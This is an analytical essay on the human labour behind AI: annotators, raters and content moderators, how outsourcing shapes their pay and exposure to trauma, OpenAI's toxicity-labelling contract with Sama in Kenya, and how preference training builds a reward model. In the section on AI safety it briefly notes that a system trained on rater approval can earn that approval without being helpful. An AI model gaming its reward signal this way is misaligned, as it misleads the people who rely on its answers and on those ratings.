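# Critical research on AI data work and its relation to AI safety research

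## What data work is and who studies it

Data work is the human labour that produces, labels, rates, checks or filters the data that companies use to build and run AI systems. A data worker is anyone paid to do it, such as an annotator who draws boxes around pedestrians in street photographs, a rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers, or a content moderator who reviews violent posts. AI companies mostly buy this work through vendors, which are contractors or online platforms, and much of the workforce lives in lower-wage countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela.

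For about fifteen years, sociologists, anthropologists and computer scientists have studied this work critically, explaining AI through the labour, ownership and power relations behind it. Many of them also dispute the priorities of AI safety research, a separate field that tries to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. But safety researchers depend on data workers too, because companies use human judgments to train chatbots to behave safely.

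### Preparing, checking and standing in

In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) sorted data work by what it does for an AI system. They studied micro-work, small tasks that platforms hand out online to large numbers of people. They used evidence from France in 2017 and 2018, including 908 questionnaire responses from workers on the platform Foule Factory, interviews with workers, clients and platform owners, and the platforms' own publicity.

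Data has to be prepared before a system can learn from it. Many of the workers in the study had recorded themselves reading short French sentences or thought up five ways to ask a virtual assistant about the weather. Others added the labels needed for supervised learning, the most common method when the study appeared. In this method, an algorithm receives pairs of inputs and answers, such as a photograph and the tag "dog", and infers a rule that it can apply to new photographs. One labeling task was to mark the tomatoes and carrots in pictures of salads. A teacher who did it in her spare time guessed that it was for a nutrition app, while an unemployed man of 25 did the same task without knowing its purpose.

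Verification happens once a system is running. For six months, one interviewee reviewed clips of people who were talking to a voice assistant and did not know she was listening. Most clips lasted three to fifteen seconds. She compared each one with the machine's transcript and corrected any mistakes.

The third function is impersonation, in which people do work that customers take to be automatic. Julie Desk, a French start-up, sold an assistant that arranged meetings by email. For eight months its founders answered every request by hand, looking for patterns they could later turn into code. Once the software existed, it got about 80% of the work right, and human operators corrected the rest and approved every reply before it went out.

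Real jobs often mix these functions. The transcriber's corrections became new training data, and Julie Desk's operators both checked a system and stood in for it. The fieldwork for *Making Data Work Count* (2023) found a similar mix at a group of annotation centres, where some teams built training sets, others validated a model's results and others completed jobs that the technology could not.

It is unclear how often human workers impersonate AI. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, cite a London investment firm's review that found no evidence of AI in 40% of 2,830 European "AI" start-ups, and they take this as a sign of how much human labour is hidden behind the label. That inference seems too strong, because a start-up with no AI may be running ordinary software and exaggerating. Their better evidence is particular cases, such as workers in Madagascar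 who watch the feeds of supposedly intelligent security cameras day and night.

Tubaro and colleagues argued that data work is a structural part of AI rather than a temporary need, because new uses need new data, finished systems still need checking, and firms have reason to use people wherever they cost less than machines. Their argument assumed, among other things, that AI would go on learning statistically from data and that investors would keep paying for it. Later developments support part of the argument. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), annotation now also underpins much of post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its first, bulk training. However, in *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia, who all reported getting less work as AI advances, with the harder and slower tasks left over. The sample is too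 small to show what is happening to total demand, but it does suggest that individual workers can get less work even while demand for human judgment continues.

### How many data workers there are

Nobody knows how many people do data work, and published estimates range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Platforms and vendors hold the relevant records and, as *Discipline and Label* (2024) notes, often treat them as proprietary. Labour force surveys rarely identify people who work through online platforms.

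At the low end, the American communications workers' union CWA refers to "tens of thousands" of data workers in the United States and globally, which is probably an underestimate. The vendor Scale AI commissioned a study from the consultancy Oxford Economics (2025), which put the American annotation market at between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion in 2024. Oxford Economics credited the industry with earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people plus 9,000 full-time jobs, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). A vendor has an interest in a large number, and an "earning opportunity" may be a few hours of tasks, but the gap between this figure and CWA's is still wide. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency, refers to "millions" of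 workers without giving a count.

The very large figures mostly come from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, in which Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023) estimated the number of online gig workers in two ways. They first collected registration figures from platforms, using website traffic to predict figures for the roughly 40% that published none. They then divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which a worker had accounts, to get 154 million people, of whom they estimated about 52 million were active.

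For the second estimate, they surveyed people online in 17 countries and received 7,015 complete responses. Of these, 956 came from people who had done short online tasks or jobs through a website or app in the previous twelve months. Scaling this up to the world gave about 435 million people, including those who work under ten hours a week and earn less than a quarter of their income this way. When the team checked its method against labour force data for Vietnam and the Philippines, its estimate for all gig workers was more than four times too high, but its estimate for people whose main occupation was gig work was fairly close.

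Much of the spread comes from the choice of threshold. In *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) estimated that online labour platforms had 163 million registered profiles. About 19 million of those had ever obtained work, and 5 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. The largest of these counts is more than thirty times the smallest.

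The bigger problem is that these are not counts of data workers. Casilli (2023) pointed out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that the World Bank's category includes freelancing as well as micro-tasks, so it covers self-employed web designers. The World Bank's follow-up note, *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, narrows the total to 156.4 million microworkers, but its list of microtasks includes filling in surveys and liking posts on social media, which may have nothing to do with AI. The method also leaves out people who label data as employees in a vendor's office, unless they also do platform tasks.

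People tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the numbers. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, say the World Bank estimated that there are 150 to 430 million "data laborers", but the World Bank never made that estimate. A global workforce in the millions is plausible, but a more exact estimate would need records that the companies have not released.

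### The critical tradition

Much of the early research concerned Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where companies and academics post small tasks for a crowd of workers. Amazon named it after a fake chess-playing machine from the eighteenth century that had a man hidden inside, and advertised it as "artificial artificial intelligence". Clients could reject finished work and refuse to pay for it, and workers had little chance of appeal. In response, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that let workers review clients, and described it in a 2013 paper. They brought to the research the workers' view of the platform and the idea that researchers might help to change a workplace as well as describe it.

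In *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler mapped the supply chain of an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, from lithium mines and smelters through data labelling to electronic waste. They presented data labelling as one link in this long chain and raised the question of who profits at each stage.

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave the hidden workforce its best-known name in *Ghost Work* (2019). They argue that it persists because each advance in automation creates new leftover tasks that only people can do, which they call the paradox of automation's last mile. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) argues that one reason firms hide these workers is to make the product seem magical to customers and let investors believe that it will scale without more staff.

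The sociologist Antonio Casilli, one of the three who proposed the typology of preparation, verification and impersonation, set data work within a broader theory of digital labour. In *En attendant les robots* (2019), he argued that platforms mostly break work into fragments and pass them to people with less pay and status, rather than abolish the work. WageIndicator's *The myth of automation* reports that he described his team as studying the people behind the scenes who make AI possible. Digital labour in this sense includes unpaid work. Williams and Miceli count website visitors who solve puzzles to prove they are human and chatbot users who click a thumbs-up, since companies use the puzzle answers and clicks to improve their systems.

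Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers in this literature from the previous decade. Researchers have not settled on one term for the workers. "Crowdworker", "microworker", "ghost worker", "rater" and "annotator" overlap heavily, and an author's choice among them often reflects whether their main concern is the platform, the task or the workers' invisibility.

### Labour research, AI ethics and AI safety

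AI ethics is a wider field than critical labour research. It covers fairness, accountability and the social harms that AI does now, in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Sarkar, for example, recounts a finding that systems for detecting abusive posts, trained on labelled tweets, were substantially more likely to classify tweets in African-American Vernacular English as abusive. Someone in AI ethics might measure that bias and study how it affects people whose posts are removed. A labour researcher would want to know who labelled the tweets, who instructed them, and whether they could object to the instructions.

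Labour researchers complain that the production of AI gets too little attention. GIZ says that policy debates often cover only bias, fairness and transparency in finished systems, and Tubaro and colleagues earlier made the same criticism of the ethical principles then being written for AI. But research on finished systems and research on production overlap. Timnit Gebru, who became known for research on bias in facial analysis, co-wrote a 2022 essay with Williams and Miceli on exploited labour in AI.

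AI safety research started from a different worry, that people might lose control of very capable machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that the outcome would then depend on whether people could keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the concept of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For a long time the field relied more on argument than on experiment. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, helped to turn it towards ordinary machine learning. The paper's examples include a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nothing in its instructions forbids it.

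Alignment, the field's central problem, means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard partly because nobody can write "be helpful" as a formula. Developers instead train on something they can measure, such as the approval of human raters, which a system can earn without being helpful. Safety researchers also try to work out what happens inside models, test them for dangerous abilities, monitor AI agents that act with little supervision, and do red teaming, which means provoking a system to misbehave to find its faults. Most of this work requires no view on human extinction, but many in the field do it because of existential risk. Some also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

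Critical labour research and AI safety research meet at two points. The more practical one is that safety training uses data workers. Companies align chatbots partly through preference training, in which people judge which of several answers is better. According to Anthropic's own account, quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, who select preferred outputs, evaluate answers and test models for safety vulnerabilities. Safety researchers may therefore have no control over, or view of, the working conditions of the people who supply their evidence about good and bad chatbot behaviour.

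The two fields also disagree about which harms come first. Williams and Miceli hold that any harm from AI, present or future, results directly from deliberate human decisions by companies in pursuit of profit. Safety researchers also worry about harm that nobody chose, caused by a system whose aims differ from those its makers meant to give it. Williams and Miceli's view implies that the remedy is to constrain the companies, but if safety researchers are right, a company with good intentions and well-paid data workers could still build something it cannot control. Some critics also make the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Because this claim is about where money and attention go, a reader can accept everything the labour researchers have found about data work without accepting it.

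## How outsourcing sets pay, pace and exposure to harm

Outsourcing puts at least one other firm between the AI company that wants data and the people who produce it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes how this works at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned vendor that supplies Google with people who rate its AI models' answers. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets the rest from at least seven staffing firms, so a rater may work on a Google project under GlobalLogic's rules with a contract from a third company. Raters on the same project can therefore have different terms. The staffing firms' temps often get no paid holidays, and their contractors get no paid time off at all, even when they are ill.

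### Who sets the price, the deadline and the score

The client and the vendor agree on the first price in the chain. Workers rarely know this price, and the client usually has more bargaining power than the vendor. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies, identifies at least 30 vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026). In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, the Brazilian journalist Tatiana Dias (2026) reports from the same investigation that Amazon uses 18 suppliers and that one tech company can account for 48% of a vendor's profits. A vendor that depends on one client for nearly half its profits can hardly leave that client, while a client with 18 suppliers can move its business if one of them raises its price.

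Google, for instance, ended its contract with Appen, one of the largest vendors, after American data workers demanded a rise from $10 to $14 an hour. The timing does not prove that the demand was the reason. SOMO argues that when tech companies push prices down or end contracts abruptly, workers bear the consequences. The figures on dependence make that plausible, but they don't show how much of a price cut vendors pass on to workers.

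Vendors have some control over pay and working conditions. Fairwork, an Oxford research project that scores companies on how they treat workers, assessed Tinkogroup, an Estonian vendor whose staff are mostly in Ukraine. The firm made 15 documented changes to its policies and employment terms during the assessment, according to Fairwork (2026). Appen told SOMO it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025, and Amazon said it works with suppliers to strengthen worker protections.

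Vendors often pay workers different rates depending on their country. Dias found a project that asked people to photograph and film their identity documents. It paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico. The vendor may have been following local wages, or the client may have valued American documents more.

Many platforms pay a piece rate, a fixed sum for each finished item. AFP (2025) reported that Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from her home in Medellín, earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen got about 10 cents a post and had to check 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds. They earned $3.50 for a completed hour, though Dias says that in many cases the money never came. With a piece rate, the worker bears the risk that an item will be slow, because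 a post about electoral law pays the same as obvious spam.

Hourly pay can have the same effect when tasks have deadlines. Vendors often give each kind of task an "average estimated time", and 69% of respondents in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had to meet one. More than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. A rater who took ten minutes would be paid for five. On Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, some tasks expired after an hour, and workers who hadn't finished earned nothing. One Outlier worker had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave, a form of red teaming, and earned nothing if the attempt failed.

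Some of this time pressure comes from vendors competing for projects. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, recalled a manager of Google rating projects telling the team to work faster or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet won the project.

Vendors also score the quality of the work, often with automated systems that flag workers whose scores drop and may suspend them. Only 14% of survey respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A business specialist on Outlier lost marks when a reviewer without that background disagreed with an answer. Managers there advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. Among all respondents, 31% said that an employer had suspended them at some point, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. One was locked out of Outlier for three months, until a friendly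 manager stepped in. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, says the platform never tells workers why it has suspended them, on the grounds that details would help scammers. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves honest workers unable to respond to whatever they are accused of. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, another Outlier worker reports getting no pay at all. The company replied to AlgorithmWatch without answering its specific questions.

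The worker usually bears the loss when tasks run out, too. A writer who goes by Katya joined a project with several hundred others at Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals to train AI models. Two days later the project stopped without warning, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. Nobody had told her who the client was. She had been counting on the job to cover the first and last month's rent on a flat, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. GIZ reports that many data workers in Asia and Africa have no written terms, which makes it hard for them to claim notice or back pay.

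Non-disclosure agreements make these terms hard to compare or contest. Workers often have to sign one when they accept a task, and Appen's terms of use forbid its workers to discuss confidential information in outside chat groups. A client may have good reasons for secrecy, such as an unreleased product or the privacy of the people in the data. But the agreements also stop workers from describing their experience to a future employer, and workers may not be told what their work is for. Dias cites an investigation which found that Appen workers in Africa had unknowingly contributed to a project for a secret American military unit.

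### The survey of American data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". Workers with a grievance had more reason to respond than contented ones, and workers outside these networks were less likely to hear of the survey. The study is good evidence that certain practices exist, but its percentages describe only the respondents, who worked for at least 28 vendors, and are much weaker evidence of how common those practices are among American data workers.

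The median wage was $15 an hour, based on 137 answers after the researchers removed two very high ones. The median working week had 29 paid hours. Multiplying the two gives $435 a week, or $22,620 a year, which is the study's figure for annual earnings. This figure is rough because workers who earn the median wage may not work the median hours, and 52 weeks of work a year is a generous assumption when projects end suddenly.

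Part-time employees, who made up 45% of the sample, earned a median of $14.60 an hour, compared with $21.00 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. However, American law does not guarantee contractors a minimum wage or overtime pay. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

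These wages do not account for time spent waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. For someone who earns $435 for 29 paid hours, three additional unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective rate from $15 to $13.59 an hour, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. This calculation is illustrative, since 30% of respondents said they were paid for waiting. Unpaid waiting can also bring pay below the legal minimum. Both reduced rates are lower than $13.75, the figure a Telus rater in Missouri gave for the state's minimum wage at the time. Only 22 respondents had calculated their own effective rate, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

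Preparation often goes unpaid as well. About a quarter of respondents, and 56% of contractors, were not paid for training time. More than half were not paid for the tests they had to pass to qualify for a project, and a worker can pass such a test without ever receiving a task.

The study concludes that the poor conditions known from the Global South are also widespread in American data work. A self-selected sample cannot establish that they are widespread, but the survey does show that insecure, badly paid data work also exists in the United States.

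### Data workers in Africa

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest picture of the African industry. The paper, a joint project of academics, a Swiss NGO and the African Content Moderators Union, maps 17 firms using company websites and union members' knowledge of the business. Five of the eight authors used to work for the vendors Sama or Majorel. The map covers 43 of Africa's 55 countries, although only ten of the 17 firms currently operate on the continent. Six have their headquarters there.

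This map shows where companies have a presence, not how many people work there. Its figures for company size are unusable. It lists one firm, Africashore, as having more than three million employees. Vendors tend to describe themselves as call centres, and the same employee may answer customers' questions and moderate posts, so it is hard to tell how much of any office's business is data work. Pidoux and colleagues say the firms mainly serve North American and European clients, but they had client data for only seven firms, and one of those, Realm Digital, works for African banks and retailers.

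The questionnaire on working conditions, which the union sent to its own network, drew 81 responses. Nearly all the respondents had been content moderators, and 67 were unemployed when they answered. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, and of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya. The results therefore mostly concern former Sama moderators in one country. Four respondents outside Kenya are too few to support the paper's statement that the pattern is consistent across companies and countries.

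Many in that group had insecure work. Of the 63 who answered the question about contracts, 15 had one of less than three months and seven had none. Of the 55 who answered the question about renewals, 20 had seen a contract renewed three times or more. Short contracts suit a vendor whose own contract with the client may end, because it can let workers go by not renewing their contracts. Of 62 respondents, 38 worked more than eight hours a day, though only 27 of 61 had contracts for such hours. One moderator described nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes.

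Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with average Kenyan earnings of about $590. All nine who earned more than $500 had worked for Sama, but so had the lowest paid. Asked about problems at work, 56 of 63 people chose low pay and 52 chose fear of reprisal for speaking up.

### Psychological injury

Some data work is dangerous because of what people have to look at. Content moderators watch killings and the sexual abuse of children. Other workers label such material so that a model can learn to recognise it, as Sama's staff did for OpenAI. Red teaming may be worse in one respect, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, because red teamers have to prompt the model to produce the disturbing output themselves, record how harmful it is and then repeat the process.

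Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023 and were suing Meta and Sama. Of the 185 people in the case, 144 volunteered for assessment, and Kanyanya classed 81% of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). His reports went to the court in December 2024 (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). The diagnoses also included generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder (The Standard, *The human cost of keeping social media clean*).

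A psychiatrist made these assessments, so they carry more weight than a self-administered questionnaire. Even if none of the 41 claimants who stayed away had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would still be about 63%. But people who join a lawsuit over trauma are more likely than their colleagues to be traumatised, and they have a stake in the result. There was also no comparison group, such as Sama employees who did other work. Kanyanya saw the moderators about a year after they had stopped moderating, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. That suggests lasting harm, but by then many had also lost their jobs. The reports cannot support the claim by Foxglove, a British non-profit backing the case, that moderating Facebook gives lifelong PTSD to "almost everyone" who does it.

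A survey of a whole workforce avoids some of these problems. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international entertainment company. They used the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress scored from 0 to 40. Of the moderators, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, and about a third scored at a level that suggests clinical depression. The study had no control group, but Spence and DeMarco cite earlier research in which 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress. The moderators' average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general sample of 535 adults. Most of the moderators were young men living in Asia, so they may differ from these other groups in ways besides their work.

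Comparisons within the company are more informative. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it less often, which fits with more exposure doing more harm. But moderators reported how often they saw content they themselves found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more of it distressing. Because everyone answered only once, the study can't separate the two explanations.

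The main evidence on the other side comes from a vendor, TaskUs. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by TaskUs employees, followed 311 of the company's moderators, who had access to a resilience programme during paid hours. Among the 131 still in the study after about 14 months in the job, the average score for secondary traumatic stress (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) went from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, which was not a statistically significant change. Burnout rose by a little over one point, which was significant but small.

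It is good news that these moderators did not get much worse, but the study can't show that the programme was the reason. There was again no control group, because the researchers thought it unethical to withhold support. TaskUs screens applicants for psychological resilience before hiring them. The 180 people who had dropped out by the last survey may include those the work had hurt most, though some had joined too late to reach it. The moderators had also been in the job for two months on average at the first measurement, so it would have missed any harm done in the first weeks.

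Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe one moderator with PTSD whom they treated in Barcelona. A single case can't show how common PTSD is among moderators, but it adds a clinical diagnosis from outside the Kenyan lawsuit. I don't think the 81% in Kenya contradicts the 24.4% in the company survey. The Kenyan figure is for severe PTSD among people who were suing, while the survey figure is for general distress among people still at work, half of whom came across distressing content once a month at most.

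Outsourcing also divides the responsibility for protecting workers from this material. The client decides what needs reviewing, and the vendor is responsible for counselling. Meta declined to comment on the Kenyan reports, but said its contracts with vendors set out expectations about counselling, training and fair pay, and that moderators can blur images or view them in black and white. In the American survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support, and 1% had a cap on the time they spent with sensitive content. Most could opt out of such work or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign a consent form for it. Opting out can also leave people who depend on a steady flow of tasks without work. One Telus worker, who had seen videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, gave this as the reason for continuing.

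### What the jobs offer

Pay that is low by American standards may be decent elsewhere. For a worker in Nairobi, the other jobs available are a better test of that than the national average. Fairwork (2025) reports that Kenya's government presents AI work as a remedy for youth unemployment, and that President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in outsourcing and other IT services. Someone who would otherwise have no job, or an informal one, may be better off at $400 a month even though the average is $590. Pidoux and colleagues did not ask their respondents what they could have earned elsewhere. The answers would probably vary a lot, since some moderators, including the union's leaders, have university degrees.

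How low the Brazilian pay looks also depends on the comparison. The $3.50 an hour for checking Meta's posts is low next to an American wage, but Dias puts average pay for data work in Brazil at under $2. A local minimum wage is a more modest standard than either, yet only 4 of the 16 platforms in a global review ensured that workers earned it, according to Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025). Wage figures alone can't settle whether a job can exploit someone who has no better option.

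Some data work pays very well. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that vendors recruit specialists at $100 an hour or more, and *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. But it is hard to estimate a year's income from an advertised rate when the hours are uncertain. Katya liked her work at Mercor and thought it paid well, but it lasted two days. A degree doesn't guarantee the better rate either. A biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their vendor had recruited experts and then given them the same tasks as everyone else.

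Many of the Americans highly value the job's flexibility. They can work from home, take breaks when they need them and fit the work around children or illness. A third of the survey respondents reported a disability. One rater had moved to online work after catching COVID three times in an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. Many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved, and a Telus worker in Virginia said that the job "could be perfect". Scale AI also says that contributors choose when and how much they work, but they can do so only while tasks are available, and 85% of the survey respondents had to be on call for periods when there were none.

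Flexibility is a weaker argument for data work in Kenya. Of the 67 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they had worked, 37 had worked only on site and three only from home. Those on site had fixed hours but lacked the security of an office job.

Even moderation appeals to some workers. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 of the moderators had moved from customer support, and half of them said that their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco had not expected this, and suggest that the company's wellbeing service, which was tailored to moderators, might explain it. Alternatively, customer support may have been worse for their wellbeing. The African moderators who went public about their conditions don't reject the work either. According to Pidoux and colleagues, they want employers to treat it as a skilled occupation, with pay and protections to match.

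## How safety training uses data workers

In November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama, the vendor whose staff in Nairobi also moderated Facebook. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture, suicide or incest in graphic detail. OpenAI wanted people to label the passages so that software could learn to recognise similar text. Perrigo (2023) reported on the project for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four Sama employees who had worked on it.

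### The toxicity filter

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to remove the worst of the training data by hand. Training a detector for harmful text takes far fewer human judgments. About three dozen Sama workers, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read passages and labelled what they contained. A detector trained on such labels through supervised learning estimates how likely a new passage is to belong to each harmful category.

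OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that it used the labels in two ways. They helped build a detector that became part of ChatGPT, where it could catch toxic answers before users saw them. They also helped OpenAI remove toxic text from its training data.

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained such a detector, though not necessarily the one that Sama's staff worked on. Harmful text is rare in ordinary use. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm, so someone labelling prompts at random would read about 2,500 to find one. The team therefore chose some of the next prompts to label at random, some that the latest version of the detector scored as probably harmful, and some with scores near 50%, where the detector was least certain. For rare categories, this found up to 22 times as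 much harmful text as random selection. The method saves labour, but annotators read a much more disturbing mixture of text than users write.

OpenAI's own auditors then rechecked samples of the labels in each category, and the team met regularly to discuss ambiguous passages and disagreements. When there were too few real examples, the team had GPT-3 write some, but people still had to label or inspect the results.

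In one of the documents that Perrigo saw, a Sama employee labelling an erotic story asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The story began with a rape and later portrayed the victim as willing. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

### What a passage cost

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, at a rate of $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. According to Perrigo, they took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. The more senior staff who checked their work could take home $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52.

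Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70. It also said workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts.

| | Figures reported by Perrigo | Sama's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Time per passage | 2 min 10 s to 3 min 36 s | 7 min 43 s |
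| OpenAI's cost per passage | 45 to 75 cents | $1.61 |
| Worker's take-home pay per hour | $1.32 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Worker's take-home pay per passage | 5 to 8 cents | 19 to 48 cents |

Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Most adults need about four minutes to read 1,000 words, so a worker with 250 passages to label could not have read many long ones in full.

The size of the contracts allows a rough check of the two accounts. OpenAI said that the work came to about $150,000 in the end, enough for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. In that time, workers would have produced between 200,000 and 333,000 labels at the employees' figures of 150 to 250 passages a shift, or about 93,000 at Sama's figure of 70. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. But the employees' figures could also fit if more than one person labelled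 each passage, or if workers often fell short of the target.

The labellers took home about 11% of the $12.50 hourly rate that OpenAI paid by Perrigo's lowest figure, and between 12% and 30% by Sama's figures. The rest was not all profit, because take-home pay excludes tax and, according to Sama, the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, staff benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

The companies and the workers also disagreed about how well the workers were protected. All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful, partly because of pressure to keep working. Richard Mathenge, another labeller, later told TIME that they "were dealing with serious trauma". Sama said workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and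 mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

### How the contracts ended

In February 2022, Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. A billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama then stopped the pilot and cancelled all its other projects for OpenAI. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the files.

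Four Sama employees said managers also gave them a different reason for the decision, which was TIME's investigation, published on 14 February, into Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing is consistent with either explanation, and both may be true.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months early. The cancellation protected workers from further exposure to the material but reduced their income. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up nearly 30% of a junior labeller's pay before commission, and others lost their jobs. One employee recalled that when managers said they wanted to stop exposing staff to such content, the workers replied that "it was a way to provide for our families".

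### How preference training works

Companies use preference training to teach a model to write better answers, since a filter can only block bad ones. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI's alignment team later applied it to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

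First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors had also written nearly 90% of the prompts, because few customers were yet prompting the model with instructions.

OpenAI then collected comparisons by having a contractor rank four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the whole set contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million paired comparisons.

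These comparisons trained a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, r. The scores have to predict which of two answers a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have the same score, the predicted probability is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%, and if A scores three points more, it is 95%.

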